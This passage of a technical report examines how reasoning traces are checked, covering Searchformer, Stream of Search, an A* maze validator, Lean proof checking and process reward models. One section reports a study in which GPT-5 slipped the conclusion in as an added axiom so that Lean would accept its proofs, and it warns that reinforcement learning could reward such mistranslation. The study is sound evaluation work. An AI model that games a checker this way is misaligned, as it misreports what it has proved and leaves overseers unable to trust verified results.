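3. If it is shorter than the trace already in the training data, put it in that trace's place. Otherwise keep the old trace.
4. Fine-tune the model on the updated data.

After three rounds they had the final version of the model they call Searchformer.

This is close to STaR with an added preference for short traces. The original data came from A\*, but new traces are never checked against A\*'s rules. Suppose a model solves the 3 × 3 maze but leaves out the line "create (1,1)". This is not a legal run of A\*, because closing (0,1) requires the algorithm to add both free neighbours. But the trace is one line shorter and still ends in an optimal plan, so it would be chosen over the real log. The selection would also accept a trace that went through a wall, as long as the final plan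 did not.

The results on 200 unseen puzzles were:

| Model | Parameters | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Trained on A\* logs | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, round 1 | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Searchformer, round 2 | 45 million | 96.0% | 93.4% |
| Searchformer, round 3 | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Plan only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
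| Trained on A\* logs | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Plan only | about 750 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Training the model on its own shortest traces did not make it worse, and the first round seems to have made it better. The differences between rounds are too small to mean much, since the standard errors on the optimal scores range from 0.6 to 1.6 points. A small model that writes a trace does about as well as a plan-only model more than ten times its size. These scores all measure the plans, not whether the traces remained legal.

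### Did Searchformer search better than A\*?

When the final Searchformer model found an optimal plan, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of the A\* program that produced its training data. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the model no longer imitates A\* and has "discovered a new way of solving a planning problem using fewer steps". But they measured the length of the text, and a trace can get shorter for other reasons.

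One possible explanation for the shorter traces is luck in breaking ties. In an empty 10 × 10 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, every cell has an *f* of 18. If A\* always breaks ties in favour of the cell nearest the goal, it closes 19 cells. With the worst luck, it closes all 100. Both runs correctly follow the same algorithm with the same heuristic. Keeping the shortest of 32 traces will therefore tend to select lucky runs, even if the model imitates A\* perfectly. A model trained on these traces may learn which choices tend to shorten the search. It would then be running A\* with a better tie-breaking rule, which is useful but much less than a new search method. The effect may be smaller in Sokoban, which has more obstacles than an empty grid.

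The model may also have learned to leave lines out of its traces, or to skip branches that A\* would have to explore. Skipping branches could improve the search, and is roughly what Lehnert and colleagues mean by discovering better heuristics. A program could tell these explanations apart by replaying each trace and checking every "close" line against the open list, but Lehnert and colleagues report only the quality of the plans and the length of the traces.

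Kambhampati and colleagues' objection to reading traces as a record of thinking also applies to counting the lines of a trace as search steps, which assumes that the trace records a search. *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), which Kambhampati co-wrote, tested this assumption on the original Searchformer project's maze models. At every size from 15 to 175 million parameters, the models wrote a significant number of correct plans after invalid traces. If a trace contains impossible moves and the plan is still right, we can't infer from the number of lines how much searching it took to find the plan. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns models that imitate A\* on mazes, not the Sokoban model behind the 26.8% figure. But if a model could not reliably write legal traces before selection, there is no obvious reason why it would write them after a selection that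 ignores legality.

The comparison also leaves out a lot of computation. A\* does a little arithmetic for each line of its log, while a 45-million-parameter model does tens of millions of operations for each token. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that simple symbolic solvers can easily handle these tasks. The comparison also excludes the hardest puzzles. Some Sokoban logs ran to nearly 100,000 tokens, but memory limits restricted the data set to logs of up to 10,000.

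### Many algorithms, and searches that fail

Searchformer's training traces all came from one algorithm, while those in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) came from several. The SoS task was Countdown, in which a player must combine four numbers with the basic arithmetic operations to make a target. There are 24 possible first moves (six pairs of numbers, with four operations for each), then 12 second moves and 4 third moves, which gives 1,152 possible sequences.

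Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 6 and 9, and the target is 30. An invented search might go like this:

1. 6 − 4 = 2, leaving 2, 3 and 9.
2. 9 × 3 = 27, leaving 2 and 27.
3. 27 + 2 = 29, which is not 30. Go back to the start.
4. 6 × 4 = 24, leaving 3, 9 and 24.
5. 9 − 3 = 6, leaving 6 and 24.
6. 24 + 6 = 30, which is the target.

In the first three lines, each equation is true and each move is allowed, but together they don't lead to a solution. A data set of ideal solutions would contain only the last three lines.

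Gandhi and colleagues wrote 12 search programs. Some were versions of breadth-first search, which tries many alternatives at one level before going deeper, and the others were versions of depth-first search, which follows one line of moves before trying another. The programs used two heuristics, or rules of thumb: how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target, and how close the numbers are to the target's factors. All 12 recorded their searches in the same format, which shows the current numbers, the goal, each move, each check against the target and each return to an earlier position. The format omits the heuristic values and the decisions to discard a branch, so a reader can check whether a move is possible but often can't tell whether the program's strategy would have chosen it.

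The programs had limited search budgets, and only about 57% of the 500,000 traces reached a solution. STaR's filter would have discarded the rest, but Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on the full set. They trained a second model on ideal solutions to the same problems, for the same number of updates. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems with new combinations of numbers, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on ideal solutions. The search-trained model did better even though it had seen correct solutions to only 285,000 problems instead of 500,000.

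The searching model's advantage probably comes partly from having more chances. A trace counts as correct if it contains a correct path to the target, so the searching model can hit several dead ends and still succeed, while the other model writes only one path. Still, the result shows that training on traces with dead ends, and even on traces that never succeed, can be more useful than training on clean solutions.

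Gandhi and colleagues examined the steps and found that the model made errors in exploring states at a rate of 0.8%, and about two arithmetic errors per trace. These errors break the rules of the game, so they would be wrong under any of the 12 programs. The researchers also compared the positions the model visited with those each program visited, dividing the number in common by the number in the longer trace. The best match, with a depth-first program, was 0.57, and the worst was 0.27, so the model did not seem to follow any single program closely. Many of its moves would be wrong if judged against any one program, even if every move were legal in Countdown.

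In the next stage, Gandhi and colleagues trained the model on its own traces, using either STaR, with 100,000 correct traces per round, or a reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short traces. Neither method required the model to keep to the strategies in its original data. After this training, the models solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 programs could solve. A standard that required the model to match one of the programs would have discouraged it from finding these solutions.

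Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, edit the traces. They take a search in which the model failed, find a point where it missed the known solution, and replace one of the moves it tried there with the right one. They delete everything after that move and let the model continue, repeating this for later moves if necessary. They then select traces based on whether the search succeeds and fine-tune the model on them. This raised accuracy by 13%, and adding reinforcement learning increased the gain to 20%.

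A simpler method would be to put the right moves at the start of the trace. The model completed about 73% of the training problems when given one correct move and 92% when given two. But it assigned these traces a lower probability, and Moon and colleagues worried that training on such unlikely text would damage its ability to search. Adding the right move after some failed attempts makes the trace look more like something the model would write itself.

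In the example above, their method might leave "6 − 4 = 2" in place and insert "6 × 4 = 24" as the next attempt. The inserted move is legal and true, so checking the individual moves could not reveal that it came from the answer key rather than from a search. The same is true of steps produced by STaR's rationalization.

### What the maze validator checks

Stechly and colleagues also use mazes and A\* logs, but they check the traces that models write. Their validator reads a trace line by line, keeps its own open and closed lists, and stops at the first error. Stopping there, as with first-error labels for mathematics, avoids counting errors that result from an earlier one.

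The validator has seven types of error. The third column gives invented examples from the 3 × 3 maze, where (1,2) is a wall:

| Error | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | A line is not a well-formed "create" or "close" operation | "create 0 1 c1", with no value for *h* |
| Wall exploration | A line creates or closes a wall cell | create (1,2) |
| Invalid neighbour | A line creates a cell that is not next to the last closed one | create (1,0) straight after closing (0,1) |
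| Already closed | A line closes a cell that is already closed | close (0,1) twice |
| Not in open list | A line closes a cell that is not on the open list | close (1,0) before creating it |
| Trace–plan mismatch | The plan differs from the path that the trace produces | The trace goes through (0,0) but the plan through (1,1) |
| Goal not reached | The trace ends without closing the goal | Stop after closing (0,0) |

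A trace–plan mismatch, in which the model writes a different path from the one its trace found, differs from the other errors because every operation in the trace may be legal. Parsing errors may reflect problems with formatting more than with search. They were the most common first error for the model trained on valid logs from one kind of maze, at about 36% of its outputs.

The seven errors do not include closing a node that lacks the lowest *f*, even though always closing the node with the lowest *f* is the rule that makes the algorithm A\*. Suppose the cell (2,1) in the small maze is free, and a trace closes (1,1) and then creates (1,0) and (2,1). The cell (2,1) has *g* = 3 and *h* = 2, so *f* = 5. Both (0,0) and the goal are on the open list with *f* = 3. A\* cannot close (2,1) at this point, although doing so would be an ordinary move in a depth-first search. Closing it triggers none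 of the errors in the table, because the cell is free, is on the open list, and has not already been closed.

The appendix to *Beyond Semantics* describes the validator as flagging violations of any of A\*'s rules. But its error breakdown uses the same seven types plus "no error", and each model's percentages add up to 100, so there is no separate category for closing the wrong node. Stechly and colleagues also state that they do not check whether traces or plans are optimal.

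The list also has no test that a trace creates every free neighbour of a closed cell, so a trace that left out "create (1,1)" would pass. It doesn't clearly require the values of *g* and *h* to be right either. The definition of a parsing error mentions "the correct arguments", which could mean correct values but more naturally means the right kinds of value.

By these rules, a valid trace is a legal search of the maze that reaches the goal and agrees with the plan. A depth-first search written in the same format could pass, even though it is not a run of A\*. Some of the mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two cells and the choice of algorithm does not affect the path. In mazes with loops, a trace could pass the validator and lead to an unnecessarily long path.

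The missing tests do not undermine Stechly and colleagues' report that models trained on valid logs sometimes reach correct plans through invalid traces, because a stricter validator could only find more invalid traces. The missing tests matter more for the claim that a model has learned A\*. A model whose traces pass 98% of the time has learned to write legal searches, but not necessarily A\* searches.

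### Leaving steps out

In *Dualformer* (2024), a follow-up to Searchformer, Su and colleagues trained models on A\* logs with some steps removed. Stechly and colleagues report that these models did better than models trained on the complete logs. They call the shortened traces semantically invalid because they no longer correspond to any run of A\*.

Whether a validator would notice depends on which line is missing. These are the results of removing a single line from the log of the 3 × 3 maze and applying the seven error types:

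| Line removed | First error |
|---|---|
| create (0,0) | Not in open list, when the trace closes (0,0) |
| create (1,1) | None |
| close (0,0) | Invalid neighbour, when the trace creates (1,0) |
| close (1,0) | Goal not reached |

All these shortened logs are equally incomplete as records of A\*, but one of them passes.

It also seems too strong to class an incomplete log with a wrong one. Every line left in a shortened log is true of the maze, because the cells are free and the costs are right. A reader could restore many of the missing lines, much as a mathematician fills in a skipped line of algebra, but couldn't repair a trace that passes through walls or belongs to a different maze in this way. Dualformer's result is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't need a complete log to benefit from it. It is much weaker evidence that the log's content doesn't matter. Testing that would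 require experiments with traces that are wrong, not just short.

### What the algorithm settles

Some steps are wrong under any search algorithm, such as moving through a wall or writing that 9 × 3 = 28. Whether other steps are correct depends on decisions that someone has to make before a program can check them.

The heuristic *h*, which estimates the remaining distance, is the least obvious of these. A\* still works if *h* is zero everywhere, in which case it is the same as Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores nodes in order of their distance from the start. In the logged run, A\* closes (0,0) and then goes straight to the goal while (1,1) is still on the open list. This is correct with the Manhattan distance, because both cells have an *f* of 3. With *h* = 0, the goal still has an *f* of 3 but (1,1) has an *f* of 2, so the algorithm must close (1,1) first. The same step in the same maze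 can therefore be correct with one heuristic and incorrect with another.

The next table compares the verdicts on several steps, still supposing that (2,1) is free and ignoring the printed values of *h*:

| Step | Exact match with the logged run | Any run of A\*, Manhattan distance | Any run of A\*, *h* = 0 | The validator's seven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close (0,0) before (1,1) | correct | correct | correct | correct |
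| Close (1,1) before (0,0) | incorrect | correct | correct | correct |
| Close the goal while (1,1) is open | correct | correct | incorrect | correct |
| Close (2,1) while (0,0) is open | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| Close (0,1) but never create (1,1) | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | correct |
| Create the wall cell (1,2) | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

Once a developer has chosen the algorithm and heuristic, and decided how to handle ties and which lines a trace may omit, a program can check whether each operation is legal. The check needs no human labels or rollouts, and a plausible style can't affect the result. These are advantages over the graders in the earlier sections, but they apply only to problems for which someone already has a suitable algorithm.

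A legal step is not necessarily useful, just as a valid step in mathematics is not. A\* often explores dead ends, and its rules require it to whenever a dead end has the lowest *f*. But rewarding only short traces with optimal plans, as in Searchformer's last stage, does not reward the model for keeping its steps legal. A developer could combine the two standards by choosing the shortest trace among those that also pass a validator. For Searchformer, this would have made the comparison with A\* much easier to interpret.

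## Can a proof checker settle whether a step is valid?

The rules of logical inference cover far more than the rules of A\*, which apply only to search. Proof assistants, such as the widely used Lean and Isabelle, are programs that mechanically apply the rules of inference to proofs written in a formal language. Lean can settle whether a step is valid if the step is written in Lean. Most reasoning traces are in ordinary language, so a person or a model has to translate each step first, and Lean checks only the translation.

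### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof starts with some hypotheses and a goal, which is the statement to prove. Each line is a tactic, an instruction that proves the goal or replaces it with simpler ones. Suppose that it rained, that rain makes the grass wet, and that a running sprinkler also makes the grass wet. The theorem below states that the grass is wet, and its last two lines prove it:

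```
theorem grass (Rained Sprinkler Wet : Prop)
    (r : Rained) (h1 : Rained → Wet) (h2 : Sprinkler → Wet) : Wet := by
  apply h1
  exact r
```

The goal is `Wet`. Since `h1` gives `Wet` from `Rained`, the line `apply h1` changes the goal to `Rained`. The hypothesis `r` is that statement, so `exact r` finishes the proof. If the last line were `exact h1`, Lean would report an error, because `h1` is the hypothesis that rain makes the grass wet, not that it rained.

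*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes two stages of checking. Lean first works out what each tactic does, using the hypotheses and its library of theorems, and records any errors. A core program called the kernel then checks that the finished proof establishes the original theorem. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, and regardless of how they found it. Persuasive comments in the proof don't affect the result.

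A proof checker's rejection is weaker evidence than its acceptance. Rejection doesn't show that the theorem is false, and in training it may only mean that the checker ran out of time. Kim and Yun allowed 15 seconds per proof, so a valid proof that took longer to check counted as a failure. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results, but 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30. Kim and Yun suggest that the shorter limits encouraged shorter proofs.

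### Training on Lean's verdicts

*Prover Agent* (2025) summarizes two ways to train models on their own checked proofs. One is expert iteration, in which a model writes proofs and trains on those the proof assistant accepts. This is much like STaR with a proof check in place of the answer check. The other is reinforcement learning. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), for example, bases its reward on whether Lean accepts the whole proof.

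This still gives one verdict per attempt, but it is stricter than checking a final answer. In the egg problem, two false equations cancelled out and the answer was right. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so every step in an accepted proof is valid. The second axiom of Feng and colleagues, that any incorrect step leads to an incorrect outcome, describes ordinary mathematics poorly but holds for Lean proofs by design. However, a rejected proof may contain many sound tactics before its first error, and a whole-proof reward penalizes all of them.

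Kim and Yun added a score for each tactic. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.10. The method subtracts the group's average whole-proof reward from this score, then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token is usually the tactic's name, such as `apply`, which largely determines what the line will do.

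Suppose Lean accepts one of four attempts, so the average reward is 0.25:

| Tactic | Score minus average | GRPO advantage | Total at first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tactic in the accepted proof | +0.75 | +1.73 | +2.48 |
| Sound tactic before the error in a rejected proof | −0.30 | −0.58 | −0.88 |
| Faulty tactic, or any tactic after it | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.93 |

Training discourages the sound tactic almost as strongly as the faulty one, because Lean's verdict on the individual tactic changes the total by only 0.05. The verdict matters more when all four attempts fail. Ordinary GRPO would then provide no training signal, but this method still penalizes the faulty tactics twice as much as the sound ones.

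Kim and Yun trained 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 examples. These are the results for one of them, STP-Lean, on miniF2F (competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics). A problem counts as solved if Lean accepts at least one of 32 or 64 attempts:

| Further training | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
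| Whole-proof reward | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Whole-proof reward and tactic scores | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| Same, with equal scores for sound and faulty tactics | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |

The tactic scores improved results on three of the four measures by 1.2 to 1.4 points over the whole-proof reward. The last row shows results without Lean's distinction between sound and faulty tactics within a rejected proof. Removing this distinction lowered performance on ProofNet by about a point but made no clear difference on miniF2F, so the miniF2F gain probably came from something else, perhaps the extra weight on the first token. When Kim and Yun spread the tactic score over all the tokens of a tactic instead, the 64-attempt score on miniF2F was 57.8%.

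### The rules allow many proofs

Lean's verdict on a tactic does not show whether the tactic was a good idea. The theorem about the grass has other possible proofs:

| Proof | Errors in individual tactics | Verdict on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| `apply h1`, then `exact r` | none | accepted |
| `exact h1 r` | none | accepted |
| `have again : Rained := r`, then `apply h1`, then `exact r` | none | accepted |
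| `apply h2` | none | incomplete |

The third proof begins by restating a hypothesis, which is valid but pointless. Kim and Yun's scoring would give this line the full score of 1, because the proof passes. The last attempt uses the sprinkler rule, a legal inference that changes the goal to `Sprinkler`. The proof cannot be finished from there, because the hypotheses don't include the sprinkler having run.

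A\* restricts the next move to nodes with the lowest *f*, but Lean has no such rule and would usually accept a huge number of tactics at a given point in a proof. A developer who wants short, readable or general proofs has to reward those qualities separately.

### Checking steps in ordinary language

In the problem about Ana's pens, whether the line "12 + 2 = 14" is valid depends on how a model translates it for Lean. If the model translates it as an equation between numbers, Lean can prove it. If the translation states that Ana has 14 pens left, with the hypothesis that this number equals 3 × 4 − 2, no proof exists. Both translations are reasonable readings of the text.

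A step in ordinary language also usually lacks a formal proof, so a program has to find one. *LeanTutor* (2025) has a model convert each step of a student's proof directly into one Lean tactic. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), Chen, Zhou and Zhang first tried something similar by asking 7-billion-parameter models for Lean proofs alongside the written reasoning. Few of the proofs passed, and those that did were often a single all-purpose tactic with little connection to the text.

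They then gave the model the easier task of writing a short record after each explanation. The record lists the premises used, the rule applied and the conclusion in formal notation. In the grass example, the premises would be `r` and `h1` and the conclusion `Wet`. A prover tests whether the conclusion follows from those premises alone. In reinforcement learning, a trace with the right answer gets a reward of 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails. A wrong answer in the correct format gets 0.1.

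Chen and colleagues tested this on ProverQA, a set of computer-generated logic problems. A model trained on final answers alone got 91.3% of the hard problems right, but only 22.0% of its outputs combined a right answer with sound reasoning. With the step checks, these figures were 93.0% and 76.1%. On a more difficult set, unlike the training problems, the share of outputs with both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 11.9% to 56.1%.

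*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses Lean's verdicts in reinforcement learning on logic problems. The improvement in soundness is large, but the figures come from a model judge. ProverQA also supplies formal versions of its problems, which removes much of the usual translation work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a trace can earn the full reward without being sound throughout, because the formal records may leave out part of the written reasoning.

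### Training graders on formally checked steps

Another approach uses a formal checker only to label training data. A PRM trained on these labels can then grade ordinary text without translating it into a formal language. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues call their version FoVer in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025).

They illustrate the labelling with a small problem. The premises are A → B, B → C and A, and the question is whether C follows. A model answers yes and gives two steps:

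1. From A → B and A, conclude B.
2. From B and A → B, conclude C.

A program called Z3 checks a step by searching for a way to make the step's premises true and its conclusion false. It finds none for the first step, so that step is valid. The second step is invalid because B can be true while C is false. The answer is right and C does follow from the problem, but the model cited A → B where it needed B → C. Rollout labeling would almost certainly mark this step correct.

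Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Half the data were logic problems checked by Z3, and half were formal proofs for grade-school word problems checked by Isabelle. Two small language models wrote the solutions. Kamoi and colleagues then trained PRMs from the same two models and tested them on ordinary text. They compared each PRM with its base model, used as a grader without further training:

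| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, AUROC | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Choosing from seven solutions, logic | 48.9% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Choosing from seven solutions, mathematics | 53.0% | 54.7% | 64.8% | 66.2% |

AUROC is the probability, as a percentage, that the PRM scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one. These are good results for a PRM trained on no ordinary-language reasoning. The gains are much smaller when the PRM is used to choose solutions, as with other PRMs.

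A proof checker verifies the labels, but not the PRM's judgements of new text. The PRM can misjudge a step, and it may apply the wrong standard. In one solution, the model rounded 5.444… to 5.44 while looking for a whole number. The rounding could not affect the answer, but the PRM scored the step 0.68, compared with 1.00 from the untrained model. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that formal data may make PRMs too strict about harmless approximations.

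FoVer uses whatever mistakes the models happen to make. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, create the mistakes deliberately, so that each faulty chain has a correct counterpart. Their method has four stages:

1. Build a chain of logical steps from rule templates, and have a prover confirm that each step follows.
2. Change one step to introduce an error that suits its rule, such as treating "exactly one of these is true" as "both or neither".
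3. Check that the new step does not follow from the earlier ones, then recompute the later steps as if it were true.
4. Translate both chains into English, using the same names and background.

One pair of reasoning chains concerns London, a character in a story. Either London grew up near the coast or London learned to navigate by sound, but not both. An earlier step establishes that London did not grow up near the coast. The correct chain concludes that London learned to navigate by sound, and the faulty chain concludes that London did not.

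One error type, which makes up 5.9% of the 20,000 training examples, is repeating a valid step whose conclusion is already established. The prover can't label this repetition an error, because the conclusion does follow. Chi and Wang chose to count redundancy as an error, so their PRM learns a standard that combines validity with usefulness.

Using this data to choose among eight solutions raised the average score on seven reasoning benchmarks from 0.528 to 0.591 for a Llama model and from 0.567 to 0.615 for a Qwen model. Chi and Wang report that both PRMs also beat majority voting, but the Llama result is doubtful. They give Llama's majority-vote average as 0.574, but the seven scores in their table average 0.609, which is higher than the PRM's 0.591. One of those scores also exceeds the supposed upper limit for any method of choosing, so the table seems to contain a mistake.

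Transfer to mathematics was weak. The Llama model's F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 19.2, but the Math-Shepherd PRM, which was trained on rollout labels, scored 31.5. Chi and Wang note that templates may not cover the range of errors that models make in open-ended reasoning.

### When the translation changes the step

The best measurements of translation errors come from a classroom. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, built a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and reports the result in ordinary language. In a study with 23 participants, mostly on linear algebra, experts compared each step with its translation. (The paper calls an accurate translation "faithful", a different use of the word from the one in this report.)

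| Students' steps | Number | Inaccurate translations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (1.7%) |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 (18.8%) |

The error rate was about eleven times as high for incorrect steps, which a checker needs to catch, as for correct ones. The most common cause was silent correction. If a student left out a transpose, so that two matrices had incompatible dimensions, the Lean statement would not compile. The system would then revise the statement until it compiled, which removed the student's mistake, and Lean could accept a step the student never wrote.

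The system also rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps that had accurate translations, or 4%. In some cases the prover couldn't find a proof, and in others the student had not said what kind of object a variable was. These errors add up over a long proof. The system marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error.

A proof checker's acceptance of a step could also be misleading. One student found that a verified step was true only because both sides reduced to 0, which was not the intended reason. In another case, the prover used the final conclusion to justify a step towards it.

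Students could compare each translation with what they meant, but in training there is usually nobody to do this, and a model that writes both the translation and the proof could get a proof accepted by changing the problem in the translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English. When the models wrote the translation and proof together, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the outputs, and the paper found no sign of systematic cheating. Even when told to prove a particular answer, the models usually reported failure if they couldn't.

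The results were worse when the models had to translate first and then prove the fixed translation. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added an axiom that was not in its translation. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In the grass example, this would mean assuming that the grass is wet in order to prove that it is. Comparing the two stages reveals an added axiom but not an error in the original translation, which was the more common problem with DeepSeek-R1.

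The experiment prompted these models but did not train them on Lean's verdicts. Reinforcement learning that rewards accepted proofs could make convenient mistranslations more common, so the lack of systematic cheating in the experiment is only limited reassurance.

One safeguard is a separate check of the translation. In *Magenta* (2026), a model judge checks whether a Lean statement matches the original question and the proposed answer, and it must approve an accurate translation even if the answer is wrong. But model judges can miss differences in meaning. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores, and their judge did not detect the change.

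### Subjects without a formal language

Mathematics is the best case for formal checking because the proof checker Lean already has a large library of definitions and theorems. But someone translating an everyday problem into Lean has to invent the predicates and axioms. Word problems generated by a program, such as those in iGSM, are easier to check because the program already records how the quantities depend on one another.

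In the STaR example, a man is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The step "he is at an airport" does not follow from the question by logic alone. A checker could accept it only with an extra axiom, such as "people meet travellers from France at airports". That axiom is false as a general rule, since some travellers arrive by train, and a weaker version with "usually" would not prove that he is at an airport. Kim and colleagues classified 105 added axioms, of which 17 stated common knowledge of this kind. Lean can verify what follows from such an axiom, but a person or a model still has to judge whether to accept the axiom itself.

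## Do valid training traces teach better than invalid ones?

Applying the standards in the previous sections takes human labels, rollouts or formal translation, and that effort is easier to justify if models learn more from valid traces than from invalid ones. Some researchers have tested this by training models on deliberately wrong traces. In one study of mazes, models trained on search logs from unrelated mazes did about as well as models trained on the right logs, and sometimes much better. In a study of word problems, a model trained on similarly swapped traces did slightly worse than one trained without traces. Valid traces seem to matter most when a problem takes more steps than the model can manage without writing them down. A weak baseline in the maze study also explains part of the disagreement between the two studies.

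### Mazes with the right logs

Stechly and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, so that no earlier training could affect the results. Each had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 944 tokens. The training set held 500,000 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, each with its A\* log and a correct plan. The tests used 1,000 new mazes of each of five kinds:

- Wilson mazes have no loops, and every loop-free layout is equally likely.
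- Kruskal mazes have no loops and many short dead ends.
- Depth-first mazes have no loops and long corridors.
- Drunkard mazes are caves that a random walk digs out of solid wall, with loops and open spaces.
- Scattered mazes have walls on a random 30% to 50% of cells, as in the Searchformer project.

One model trained on Wilson mazes and another on scattered ones. A plan counted as correct if it was a legal route to the goal, even a long one. A trace counted as valid if it passed the validator described earlier, which accepts any legal search that reaches the goal and matches the plan.

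| Test mazes | Wilson-trained: correct plans | Of these, valid traces | Scattered-trained: correct plans | Of these, valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9% | 97.7% | 40.8% | 89.0% |
| Kruskal | 83.2% | 97.2% | 44.6% | 93.0% |
| Depth-first | 54.0% | 92.0% | 19.9% | 85.4% |
| Drunkard | 0.0% | – | 62.1% | 85.2% |
| Scattered | 0.0% | – | 56.2% | 81.1% |

Both models saw only valid logs in training, yet between 2% and 19% of their correct plans followed an invalid one.

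The gap grew on longer problems. In a separate experiment, Stechly and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A\* logs ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on shorter and longer ones. The last two columns below combine the published figures to give shares of all the test mazes:

| Length of A\* log | Correct plans | Of these, valid traces | Solved with a valid trace | Solved with an invalid trace |
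|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% | 67.8% | 5.0% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% | 59.6% | 8.2% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% | 21.6% | 13.4% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% |

Among the model's correct plans, the share with valid traces fell from 93.2% on the shortest mazes to 51.8% on the longest. This is mostly because the model solved far fewer of the longest mazes with a valid trace. The proportion it solved with an invalid trace was low for the shortest mazes and only slightly higher for the longest.

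Stechly and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of A\* without its mechanism. Longer logs would account for some of the fall, because they give more chances for a slip and the validator rejects a trace for a single slip. But if slips came at a steady rate, the 87.9% pass rate for logs averaging roughly 2,250 tokens would imply about 78% for the longest group, which actually scored 51.8%. The sharp drop just past the training lengths supports their conclusion, since a program running A\* would not be affected by the length of its training examples.

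### Mazes with the wrong logs

For the main test, Stechly and colleagues shuffled the logs among the problems. Each training example kept its own maze and correct plan, but its log now described a search of an unrelated maze with a different start and goal. These swapped traces have the right format and describe a legal search, but they contain no information about the maze in the question. The researchers trained a third model on Wilson mazes and plans without logs.

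| Test mazes | Wilson, no trace | Wilson, right trace | Wilson, swapped trace | Scattered, right trace | Scattered, swapped trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Drunkard | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Scattered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% | 89.1% |

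None of the traces from the swapped models were valid. Most went wrong by closing a cell that the search had not yet opened, or by entering a wall. These models' plans were still as good as those from models trained on the right logs, and for the scattered mazes they were far better.

Chance differences between training runs don't explain the result for scattered mazes. With a different random starting point, the model trained on right traces scored 64.9% and the swapped one 86.8%. Shuffling the logs in a different order gave 86.4%. The Wilson models have no such repeats, so the difference between 79.9% and 83.3% may be noise. No model was trained on scattered mazes without traces, so we don't know how much swapped traces help there.

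Stechly and colleagues also mixed right and swapped logs in a training set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Plan accuracy fell as they swapped some of the logs, then recovered as the set approached full swapping, where it matched or exceeded the accuracy with right logs. These are the figures for three of the mixtures, again with two calculated columns:

| Share of logs swapped | Correct plans | Of these, valid traces | Solved with a valid trace | Solved with an invalid trace |
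|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 64.7% | 84.9% | 54.9% | 9.8% |
| Half | 61.8% | 81.2% | 50.2% | 11.6% |
| Three quarters | 60.0% | 30.3% | 18.2% | 41.8% |

The researchers infer that traces help by being consistent rather than correct. Another explanation for the dip with mixed data is that the model learns both to rely on its trace and to ignore it, with fewer examples of each. Training on only the 25,000 correct traces from the half-and-half mixture would show how much of the dip comes from having less data, but the published experiments do not include this run.

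### A word problem with checkable steps

Puduppully and colleagues ran similar experiments on iGSM, the computer-generated word problems that Ye and colleagues designed to study how models reason. Two of the researchers who ran these experiments also worked on the maze study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The manatee example from the first section comes from an iGSM problem, which gives these facts in random order:

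- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
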